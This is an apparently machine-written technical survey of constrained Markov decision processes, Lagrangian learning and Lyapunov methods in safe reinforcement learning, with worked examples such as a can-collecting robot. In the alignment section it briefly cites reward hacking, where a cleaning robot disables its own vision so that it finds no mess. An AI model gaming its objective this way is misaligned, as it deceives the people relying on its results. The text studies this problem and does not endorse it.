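# Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Lyapunov Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning, from the 1990s to the Alignment Era

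## Reinforcement learning, safety during learning, and the question of continuity

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid harm, both during and after training. Much of its theory comes from two older fields, operations research and control engineering. Operations researchers, who study how to run queues, networks and factories well, developed the constrained Markov decision process, in which a decision maker pursues one goal while keeping the expected total of another quantity, called a cost, under a limit. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced late in the nineteenth century, to prove that a moving system will settle down or stay within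 bounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both in a single chapter on safety.

### A robot that collects cans

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions.

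Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), give the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

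A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one can per step for ever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. The usual measure of a policy π is its expected return,

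J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do.

Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities open. Suppose that waiting brings in one can per step and searching brings in two on average, unless the battery dies. A search on a high battery runs it down to low half of the time, and a search on a low battery strands the robot one time in ten. With γ = 0.9 and a high battery at the start, the policy that always searches has an expected return of about 16.5, including the penalties for rescues. The policy that recharges whenever the battery is low has an expected return of 13.8. Because the designer set the penalty for a rescue at three cans, searching on a low battery yields a higher expected return than recharging, so an agent that maximises reward will sometimes strand itself.

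### Why trial and error is dangerous

This calculation assumed that the probabilities were known. A learning agent starts without them, and the direct way to find out how often searching on a low battery ends badly is to try it. Researchers call this exploration, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn from them. One common method usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random.

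An agent that tries a bad action in a video game loses a few points. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out that elsewhere a bad action may destroy the agent, as when a robot helicopter flies into the ground, or trap it in a state it cannot leave. They added that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random actions, since the agent may pursue one bad plan for a long time. Engineers often guard against such risks with hand-written rules, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments, gives the similar example of an untrained factory arm flailing near people. A barrier solves the problem for the arm, but not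 for systems that have to work among people.

The obvious way to keep learning safe is to train in a simulator. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 relied on simulators, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei acknowledged in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expected that simulators would prove inadequate for tasks that involve people or very complex systems, and that training would move into the real world. Much of the case for safe exploration rests on that forecast. Simulation also weakened the case in the older literature. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) granted that engineers who know a system's dynamics can do the learning in simulation, where safety is not an issue, and their own examples assumed known dynamics. But simulation does not remove every safety concern because, as they also noted,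 it may be difficult or even impossible to determine after learning has stopped whether the resulting policy is safe in all situations.

### A limit on an expected total

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more costs besides the reward. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected discounted total of a cost, J_C(π), in the same way as the expected return. With a single cost the problem is to

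maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. With several costs each has its own limit, and a policy that respects them all is feasible. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the standard book on the subject, had in mind a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. For small models with known probabilities, linear programming finds an optimal policy.

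If each rescue of the can-collecting robot has a cost of 1, the policy that always searches has an expected discounted cost of about 0.70. If the designer sets the limit at half of that, 0.35, the best feasible policy is random when the battery is low, searching with probability about 0.7 and otherwise going home to recharge. A fixed penalty for each rescue cannot single out this policy, because the best policy always searches when the penalty is below about 6.8 cans and always recharges on a low battery when it is above that.

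Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer who puts safety into the reward as a penalty cannot work out in advance how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI illustrated the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on each unit of cost. Algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier are called Lagrangian, or primal-dual, methods.

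The formula has barely changed since then. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, still uses it to introduce safe reinforcement learning.

### A number that must fall at every step

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that must fall, or at least not rise, along every permitted path. Perkins and Barto describe it as a kind of energy that the system keeps losing. A ball rolling on a flat surface loses its energy to friction, so we can predict that it will stop, even without knowing where. The number can also be something more abstract, such as the distance to a goal.

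Perkins and Barto turned this into a rule for learning agents. Let T be the set of states that the agent should reach, and let L be positive everywhere outside T. For every state s outside T, every action that the agent may take there and every next state s′ that may result, either s′ lies in T or

L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is a fixed positive number. Suppose the can-collecting robot is on its way home, L is its distance from the charger in metres, and the designers permit only movements that bring it at least half a metre closer. From ten metres away it arrives within twenty steps, and it never strays further off than it was at the start. None of this depends on how the robot chooses among the permitted movements. It may be following a finished policy or acting at random, which is why the guarantee also covers the learning period.

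The method requires someone to supply the Lyapunov function L, and Perkins and Barto acknowledged that finding one may not be easy. They also said that their approach mainly suits tasks where a system must reach a region, stay in it or follow a path, and that restricting the agent with L may rule out better behaviour that would also have been safe.

### Where the two ideas part

The cost limit applies to an average over many possible runs. A robot with a feasible policy can still strand itself three times in one week if it does so rarely enough in other weeks to keep the average within the limit. Limiting the average is usually good enough for flat batteries or network delays, but it may not be for injuries. Researchers have proposed stricter variants, including limits on the probability of a large total cost and on the average cost of the worst runs. The Lyapunov condition restricts every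 step, but it controls only where the system goes and does not limit other costs along the way.

The two approaches also differ in what they guarantee during learning. A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues remark, does not specify how to explore without breaking the limits, which is left to the algorithm. Perkins and Barto restrict the choices available to the agent, so their restriction holds from the first step.

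A limit on average cost becomes a prohibition when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because a feasible policy must then avoid the cost at every step with probability 1. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this case a CMDP and observes that it amounts to an ordinary MDP with fewer permitted actions in each state. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) argued that safety is more naturally defined over a whole trajectory than over single steps. They then used a Lyapunov function to break a limit on total cost into conditions that an algorithm can check state by state. The function has to satisfy its condition only on average over the possible next states, which is a weaker requirement than the one above.

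### The alignment turn

Between about 2014 and 2017, machine-learning researchers began to study the risks from capable AI with wrong objectives. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a significant increase from 2015 on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and finds that a significant share of the papers concern safe reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were prominent supporters of the field. Yet according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), it still had no conference of its own, and its researchers met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), its first concern was alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its users intend.

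*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated these worries in ordinary machine learning terms. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, rather than scenarios about superintelligence. They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. It may knock over a vase because cleaning is quicker that way (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Both come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are impractical to check often: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it cannot keep asking people what they have lost. The other two problems can occur even when the objective is right. In safe exploration, the robot may experiment with mopping strategies but must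 never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In distributional shift, strategies learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Safe exploration was therefore on the new agenda, though somewhat removed from the fear of wrong objectives that drove that agenda. It had more earlier work to draw on than the other four problems on the list. Amodei and colleagues called it "arguably the most studied" of the five and referred readers to existing reviews.

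Some alignment researchers doubted that constraints would help with the rest. A designer who can write down the wrong reward can also write down the wrong cost, so constraints might only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not strike a human" would carry over from one task to another more easily than a reward for assembling widgets.

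### Continuation, courtesy or reinvention

Researchers studied constrained models throughout the 1990s, and Altman published a book on them in 1999. Perkins and Barto published work on Lyapunov-based agents in 2001 and 2002. Constrained policy optimization in 2017, the Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues in 2018 and Safety Gym in 2019 brought both ideas into deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with large neural networks. Since 2023, researchers have applied constraints to training language models, the systems behind chatbots.

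The researchers of 2017 to 2019 may have depended on the earlier results, cited them as a courtesy while starting afresh, or unknowingly reinvented parts of them. The order of events does not show which. Achiam and colleagues called the CMDP "standard and well-studied", while a year later Chow and colleagues wrote that CMDPs had "not been very popular" in reinforcement learning. Both can be true if the theory was mature but few people who trained agents used it. There is also some reason to suspect insularity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) that found close-knit networks in the AI safety community and a risk of intellectual monoculture. However, that study looked at forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, whose participants may not be the people who write papers on constrained control.

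Proofs are the best evidence that later work depends on earlier work, because a theorem either needs an earlier result or does not. Achiam and colleagues search only among policies that depend on the current state and not on time, and they justify this with a result from the older theory. A proof holds only under its assumptions, however, and simulations show what an algorithm does when those assumptions fail. The weakness of simulations is that authors usually pick their own tasks. Ray and colleagues complained in 2019 that different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods hard to compare. Shared benchmarks address this problem. Reference lists show what authors knew or wished to acknowledge, but not how much a citation mattered. A missing citation is weak evidence of ignorance, since authors also learn ideas from textbooks and teachers. The use of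 constraints in language models can show which parts of the mathematics remain useful far from queues and robot arms, even where nobody involved had read the work of the 1990s.

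## What was proved about constrained decision processes by 1999

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes grew out of linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne showed in the early 1960s how to turn an ordinary MDP into a linear program, as Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre recount in *The Linear Programming Approach*. In that form, a limit on expected cost is one more inequality. Cyrus Derman devoted a chapter of a 1970 book to such limits, and *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) treats that chapter as the starting point of the subject. Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk extended Derman's results in Leiden around 1980. In the mid-1980s Frederick Beutler and Keith Ross used a Lagrange multiplier to solve problems with a single limit. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov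 decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) traces the modern approach to a geometric treatment developed by Vivek Borkar. Eitan Altman extended the theory in a series of papers in the 1990s and in the 1999 book.

The problems came from inventory control, maintenance and telecommunications. Kallenberg mentions a stock manager who minimises total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. Derman's book also dealt with maintenance, such as deciding when to replace an ageing machine. In telecommunications the usual conflict is between delay and power. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) explain that sending at the highest possible power keeps delays short, because a stronger signal is more likely to get through, so the designer has to limit average and peak power. Altman applied the theory to queues, for instance to decide which of several queues a server should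 attend to first. In all these problems the probabilities were given, and the task was to calculate a policy from them without any learning.

### From policies to shares of time

Expected return depends on a policy in a complicated way, since a change in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. The linear program avoids this difficulty by describing a policy through the situations it leads to. Its variables are the policy's occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each pair of state and action:

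x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, the share x(s, a) is the probability that the agent was in state s and took action a at the last step.

If r(s, a) is the average reward and c(s, a) the average cost of taking action a in state s, then

J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and J_C(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ),

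where the sums run over all pairs. Both are linear in x, which is what a linear program needs.

The shares cannot be just any numbers, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The starting step contributes (1 − γ)μ(s) to the share of s. At any later step the agent has come from some pair (s′, a′) one step before, and since the arrival is one step later it counts γ times as much as the departure. Adding these up gives one flow-balance equation for each state:

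Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

The sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The constrained problem is now to choose numbers x(s, a) ≥ 0 that maximise J, satisfy the balance equations and keep J_C at or below the limit d.

The can-collecting robot shows how this works in practice. Assume that a rescued robot starts again with a full battery, and leave out waiting, which the best policy never uses. Three shares remain: h for searching on a high battery, l for searching on a low one, and g for going home to recharge. With γ = 0.9 the balance equations are

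h = 0.1 + 0.9 (0.5h + 0.1l + g) for the high battery, and

l + g = 0.9 (0.5h + 0.9l) for the low one.

A search on a low battery ends in a rescue one time in ten, so the expected discounted number of rescues is 0.1l / 0.1 = l, and the limit of 0.35 means l ≤ 0.35. Such a search earns 1.5 on average after the rescue penalty, so we maximise 10(2h + 1.5l). The solution is h = 0.494, l = 0.350 and g = 0.156, with an expected return of 15.1.

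To recover a policy, divide each share by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. On a low battery the robot searches with probability 0.350 / 0.506, or about 0.7, which is the policy that the previous section gave without explanation. In states with a total share of zero the choice does not matter, since the agent never gets there.

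The policy read off in this way does produce the shares it came from. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a short proof, partly based on Altman's book. If we write each share as the total for its state times π(a | s), the balance equations contain only the state totals. There are as many equations as states, and they have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The state totals that π actually produces satisfy the same equations, so they equal the original totals.

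The same argument applies to any policy, even one that remembers the entire past or changes its rule over time. Its shares also satisfy the balance equations, so the policy we read off from them has the same expected return and costs. An agent in a discounted CMDP therefore loses nothing by using a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, provided that it may randomise. Achiam and colleagues needed this result in 2017.

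The program has one variable per pair of state and action, one equation per state and one inequality per limit, and standard software solves it. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released in November 2026 also applies to it. The number of arithmetic steps this algorithm takes does not grow with the length of the numbers in the problem, unlike that of the older methods Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

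A queue without a maximum length has infinitely many states, so its program has infinitely many variables. Altman dealt with this case in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994). Stationary policies remain optimal, but one cannot expect to solve the program in a finite number of operations. The paper gives two ways to approximate it by finite programs and proves that the resulting values and policies converge to the right ones. The infinite problem is sometimes easier than the finite one, so for a system of several finite queues, Altman first solved the version with unlimited queues and used the answer to build a nearly optimal priority rule for the finite system.

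### The price of cost

The second way to solve a CMDP replaces the limit with a price. For a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent picks λ after seeing the policy and tries to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without bound. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

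In the dual problem, the opponent instead chooses the multiplier λ first, and the agent then chooses the best policy for that λ. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, for which many algorithms exist. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so the dual value is never lower than the constrained optimum. Any difference between the two is called a duality gap.

A finite CMDP with at least one feasible policy has no duality gap. This follows from the linear program, because a linear program with a finite optimum always has the same value as its dual. Written out, the dual is to minimise

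Σ μ(s) V(s) + λd

over λ ≥ 0 and one number V(s) per state, subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where the sum runs over the next states s′. At the solution, V(s) is the best expected return from s when the agent pays λ for each unit of cost.

A problem with a single state illustrates these results. The agent repeatedly chooses between "fast", with reward 1 and cost 1, and "slow", with reward 0.2 and cost 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on total discounted cost is 3. Always choosing fast gives a return of 10 at a cost of 10, and always choosing slow gives a return of 2 at no cost. The balance equation requires only that the shares of fast and slow add up to 1. If f is the share of fast, the cost is 10f, so f can be at most 0.3. The best stationary policy chooses fast with probability 0.3 and has an expected return of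 10(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 4.4.

Now take the dual. At price λ, fast is worth 1 − λ per step and slow is worth 0.2, so the dual value is

10 × max(1 − λ, 0.2) + 3λ.

Below λ = 0.8 this equals 10 − 7λ, which falls as λ rises. Above 0.8 it equals 2 + 3λ, which increases with λ. The minimum is therefore 4.4, at λ = 0.8, the same value as before. The multiplier is also the return gained by loosening the limit by one unit, so raising the limit from 3 to 4 would increase the return by 0.8.

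With infinitely many states, further assumptions are needed to show that there is no gap. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), Altman proved this under suitable conditions, both for models in which the process eventually leaves the states that matter and for models with a stability property expressed through Lyapunov functions. Such proofs often assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly below every limit. Most earlier schemes for approximating infinite CMDPs by finite ones needed a condition of this type, but Altman's 1998 scheme did not. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre warn that even when the two values agree, there may be no solution that attains them, and then there is no optimal policy to read off.

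### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. The fast/slow problem has only two deterministic stationary policies. Always choosing fast breaks the limit, and always choosing slow earns 2, less than half of what the random policy earns.

As with the robot, a fixed penalty does not help. At any penalty below 0.8 per unit of cost the agent always plays fast, and at any penalty above 0.8 it always plays slow. At exactly 0.8 both actions are worth 0.2, so all policies are equally good, including those that break the limit. An algorithm for ordinary MDPs may therefore return "always fast" even when given the correct penalty. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often,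 every strategy has expected winnings of zero, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

An agent needs little randomness, which follows from the linear program. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of equations and limits. A CMDP with n states and K limits thus has an optimal solution with at most n + K positive shares. Each state that the agent visits needs one positive share, which leaves at most K extra actions. With one limit, the agent has to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions. The robot reaches the n + K bound, with two states, one limit and three positive shares.

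Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that the same bound holds for countably many states. They also found that if policies may change over time, there is always an optimal one that stops randomising after some step, whereas a stationary random policy may have to randomise forever. In the fast/slow problem, the agent can play fast for three steps, randomise only on the fourth by playing fast with probability of about 0.4, and play slow from then on. The expected cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.729, or 3, and the expected return is again 4.4.

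Designers may still prefer to avoid randomness. Szepesvári remarks that if a website shows each customer something different at random, it becomes hard to explain or account for what any one customer saw. But requiring a deterministic stationary policy can greatly reduce the return, and it makes the problem much harder to solve. Filar and Krass showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for a class of CMDPs with average rewards, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist. In 2000 Feinberg proved a similar result for discounted problems.

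Feinberg's proof uses the puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The towns are states, the roads are actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves home. A deterministic policy that comes home every m steps earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γᵐ). An upper and a lower limit can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), where N is the number of towns. A deterministic policy that takes N steps to come home must visit every town once, so a fast way to tell whether a feasible deterministic policy exists would also solve the puzzle. If the agent may randomise, the question becomes an ordinary linear program again.

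### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are known. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, worked out when small changes in these quantities, or in the discount factor, leave the optimal value and policy nearly unchanged. Under those conditions, small errors should have little effect on the return, but they can still push the cost over the limit, because an optimal policy usually incurs all the cost it is allowed. For example, if a search on a low battery strands the robot 12 times in a hundred instead of ten, the policy calculated above has an expected cost of 0.41, which exceeds the limit of 0.35.

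The state space must be finite or, if infinite, satisfy Altman's conditions. The simple version of the theory also discounts the reward and all the costs at the same rate. Feinberg showed in the same 2000 paper that with many limits, each with its own discount factor, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

Operations researchers often care about the long-run average per step instead of a discounted total, and under that criterion stationary policies can fall short of the optimum. Kallenberg gives an example with, in effect, two rooms. An agent in the first room may stay or move to the second, which it can never leave and where each step earns a reward of 1. After the opening moves, 7/16 of runs are in the second room and 9/16 are in the first. On average over all runs, the agent may spend at most half its time in the second room. If a stationary policy leaves the first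 room with any positive probability, every run eventually ends up in the second room and the limit is broken. If the probability is zero, the average reward stays at 7/16. The optimal policy achieves 1/2 by letting the agent move with probability 1/9 at the first step and never again. Hordijk and Kallenberg found a general method for calculating optimal policies, but it has to go through all deterministic policies, and Kallenberg calls it unattractive for practical problems.

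### What an expected total can hide

Kallenberg's two-room example also shows a weakness of the whole approach. The limit allows the agent to spend half its time in the second room, but the agent meets it only on average across runs. In the long run, half the runs spend all their time there and the other half spend none.

Discounted problems have the same weakness. With K limits there is always an optimal policy that draws lots once, at the very start, among at most K + 1 deterministic policies and then sticks to the result. Piunovskiy and Zhang extended this result to more general models, and Altman's 1998 paper includes a linear program for calculating such mixtures. In the fast/slow problem the agent would play fast for ever with probability 0.3 and slow for ever with probability 0.7. The theory ranks this lottery level with the two policies described earlier:

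| Policy | Expected cost | Expected return | Cost of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.3 at every step | 3 | 4.4 | Between 2 and 4 in roughly two runs out of three |
| Fast three times, a draw on the fourth step, then slow | 3 | 4.4 | 2.71 or 3.44 |
| One draw at the start, then always fast or always slow | 3 | 4.4 | 10 or 0 |

If the cost is radiation received by a patient, the last row is unacceptable, but the CMDP allows it. A limit on expected cost does give some protection when costs cannot be negative. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction d/k of runs can have a total cost of k or more. For a limit of 3 and a total cost of 10, that fraction is 30%, and the lottery reaches it exactly. The protection is weak against rare disasters, because a cost of 3,000 in one run out of a thousand also averages 3.

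A discounted constraint can also allow harm that happens late. At γ = 0.9, a cost at step 50 is multiplied by about 0.005. If an accident has a cost of 1 and the limit on discounted cost is 0.01, a policy certain to cause an accident at step 50 is feasible.

These faults arguably lie in the choice of cost, not in CMDPs themselves. If the designer gives an accident a cost of 1, ends the process when one occurs and does not discount, the expected total cost is the probability of an accident, so the limit caps that probability directly. Altman's 1998 paper covers undiscounted totals of this kind. This is a good answer for a disaster that the designer can name in advance. But a limit of one in ten thousand is only as reliable as the estimate of a very small probability, which again depends on the assumption of a known model.

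The answer also doesn't change the fact that a limit on an expected value lets good luck in some runs offset harm in others. Szepesvári gives a small example with two starting places and only one step that counts. An agent that starts on the right gains one point of reward and one point of safety without doing anything. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which changes neither total, or move, which gains a point of reward and loses a point of safety. The limit requires that expected safety not be negative. If the agent always starts on the left, it must never move. If it is equally likely to start on either side, it should always move from the left, because the safety gained in runs that start on the right offsets the loss. The right action for an agent on the left therefore depends on how likely it was to start on the right.

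Bellman's principle of optimality, which underlies most methods for ordinary MDPs, requires an optimal policy to remain optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes (1996)* raised the objection within operations research that when constraints apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Constraints on the sample path, which each run must satisfy by itself, avoid this problem.

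A limit on the expected average cost is usually good enough for networks and queues because it also limits the average cost of a single long run. Under a stationary policy, the two averages are equal with probability 1 if every policy eventually brings the system back to the same set of states. A router that handles millions of packets a day will therefore have an average delay close to the expected one, but a robot that can be destroyed by one fall down a staircase may not run long enough for its costs to average out.

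## Guarantees for agents that learn under cost limits

A learning agent cannot write down the linear program for a CMDP because it does not know the transition probabilities. It has to estimate rewards and costs from experience, and it incurs the costs of every policy it tries. Most of the theory addresses only whether learning ends with a feasible policy, not whether the policies used before then are feasible too.

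### Learning algorithms from 1998 to 2015

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of a donkey standing between two plates of food. While it eats from one, somebody may steal the other. The donkey must eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. Their method extends Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. It keeps a separate estimate for each criterion. Food comes first, but only up to the amount needed for survival, so all policies that provide enough count as equal on food and are ranked by how few plates are stolen.

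The method applies this cap at every step of the calculation, so extra food in lucky runs cannot make up for hunger in unlucky ones. A policy that passes the test meets the requirement, but the method may miss the best policy. In a 2004 revision, Gábor and colleagues thanked Peter Geibel for pointing out a problem with how the original paper converted the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

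Geibel had proposed a different approach in 2001, in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, then used it to control a tank that feeds a distillation column. Some states count as errors, for example a pressure at which a chemical plant may explode. The risk of a policy is the probability of ever entering such a state, which a CMDP can limit as an undiscounted expected cost. The agent maximises

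ξ × (expected return) − risk.

With ξ = 0, the algorithm learns the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ step by step until the risk becomes too high. On a grid of 36 squares with a risk limit of 13%, the policy with the highest return broke the limit from two of the 25 possible starting squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that stayed within the limit from all 25.

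Geibel and Wysotzki called their algorithm heuristic. They knew from Feinberg and Shwartz that the best policy may have to randomise, but they considered only deterministic policies, for efficiency and predictability. They also warned that the algorithm may oscillate when the return is discounted and the risk is not.

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts that learn together. The critic estimates how good the current policy is, and the actor uses these estimates to improve the policy. In *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, Borkar (2005) added a Lagrange multiplier as a third quantity to learn. *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) calls this the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs. Borkar proved that it converges in the long run, for average costs and for problems small enough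 to store one entry per state. The general idea was slightly older, as *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists a primal-dual method that Vázquez-Abad and colleagues published in 2002. Bhatnagar extended the actor-critic approach to large state spaces in 2010 and, with Lakshmanan, in 2012.

In 2007 Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya tried gradient projection. Once the policy reaches a cost limit, their algorithm removes the part of each update that would raise the cost further. Achiam and colleagues objected that this cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

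In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) limited either the probability of a large total cost or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the expected total cost. In the fast/slow problem, a policy that chooses once, at random, between always fast and always slow meets the limit on expected cost. But the worst 30% of its runs cost 10 on average, so a limit on that average can rule this policy out. Their algorithms also adjust a Lagrange multiplier during learning, and they proved that these algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, which no small change can improve.

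### Why the price of cost lags behind

The simplest Lagrangian method improves the policy for the reward r − νc and then updates the multiplier ν, the price of a unit of cost:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)).

The learning rate α is a small positive number. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit d and falls when the cost is below it. The maximum keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring costs.

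This update follows from the dual problem, which is to find the Lagrange multiplier that minimizes the agent's best achievable Lagrangian value. The derivative of that value with respect to the multiplier is d − J_C(π), where π is the best policy at the current multiplier. The best policy also changes with the multiplier, but this has no first-order effect because the policy was already optimal. Economists call this result the envelope theorem, and Borkar's analysis uses it. Changing the multiplier in proportion to J_C(π) − d is therefore a gradient descent step on the dual.

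The argument requires the policy to be close to optimal for the current multiplier. The proofs ensure this with step sizes that shrink at different speeds. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so the multiplier stays nearly constant while the actor learns, and the policy has nearly finished adapting before the multiplier changes much. In practice the step sizes often do not shrink. When Achiam and colleagues ran a primal-dual method for comparison, they kept the step size α constant.

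The fast/slow problem, with its cost limit of 3, shows what happens before the process settles. Suppose ν starts at 0, α = 0.01, and the agent always finds the best policy for the current ν. While ν is below 0.8, that policy is to play fast all the time, at a cost of 10. Each update raises ν by only 0.07, so the first twelve policies all cost more than three times the limit. At ν = 0.84 the agent switches to playing slow all the time, and ν falls by 0.03 per update. Two updates later ν is 0.78, and the agent plays fast again.

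This continues forever, with the agent playing fast in about three updates out of ten. Each policy costs either 10 or nothing, but the average cost over all updates approaches 3 and the average return approaches 4.4, the best any feasible policy can achieve.

A larger α would shorten the first phase but make the later swings in the Lagrange multiplier bigger. Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violations, but it can make the agent overcautious and does not remove the lag. Achiam and colleagues point out that the multiplier may fall while the agent is still clumsy, and may then be too low when the agent learns a new behaviour, such as running. A guarantee that holds only in the limit does not cover these intermediate policies.

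### Reward constrained policy optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted the three-speed scheme to neural networks. They wanted to handle limits that a critic cannot learn directly. A critic learns by comparing its estimate for one state with the next reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state. This works for discounted sums, but not for some constraints, such as a limit on average torque over a whole run.

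They therefore used two versions of the cost. The actor and the critic learn from the penalised reward r − λc, discounted in the usual way, where the multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty. The algorithm updates λ using the original constraint, which is the one the designer cares about, measured over complete runs.

Tessler and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. That is, an agent trained only to lower the penalty must end up within the limit wherever it starts. The condition is plausible for a torque limit, since a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. It is less plausible for a robot that must act to stay safe, because training may settle on an unsafe policy that no small change improves. The theorem also does not show that the final policy is the best feasible one.

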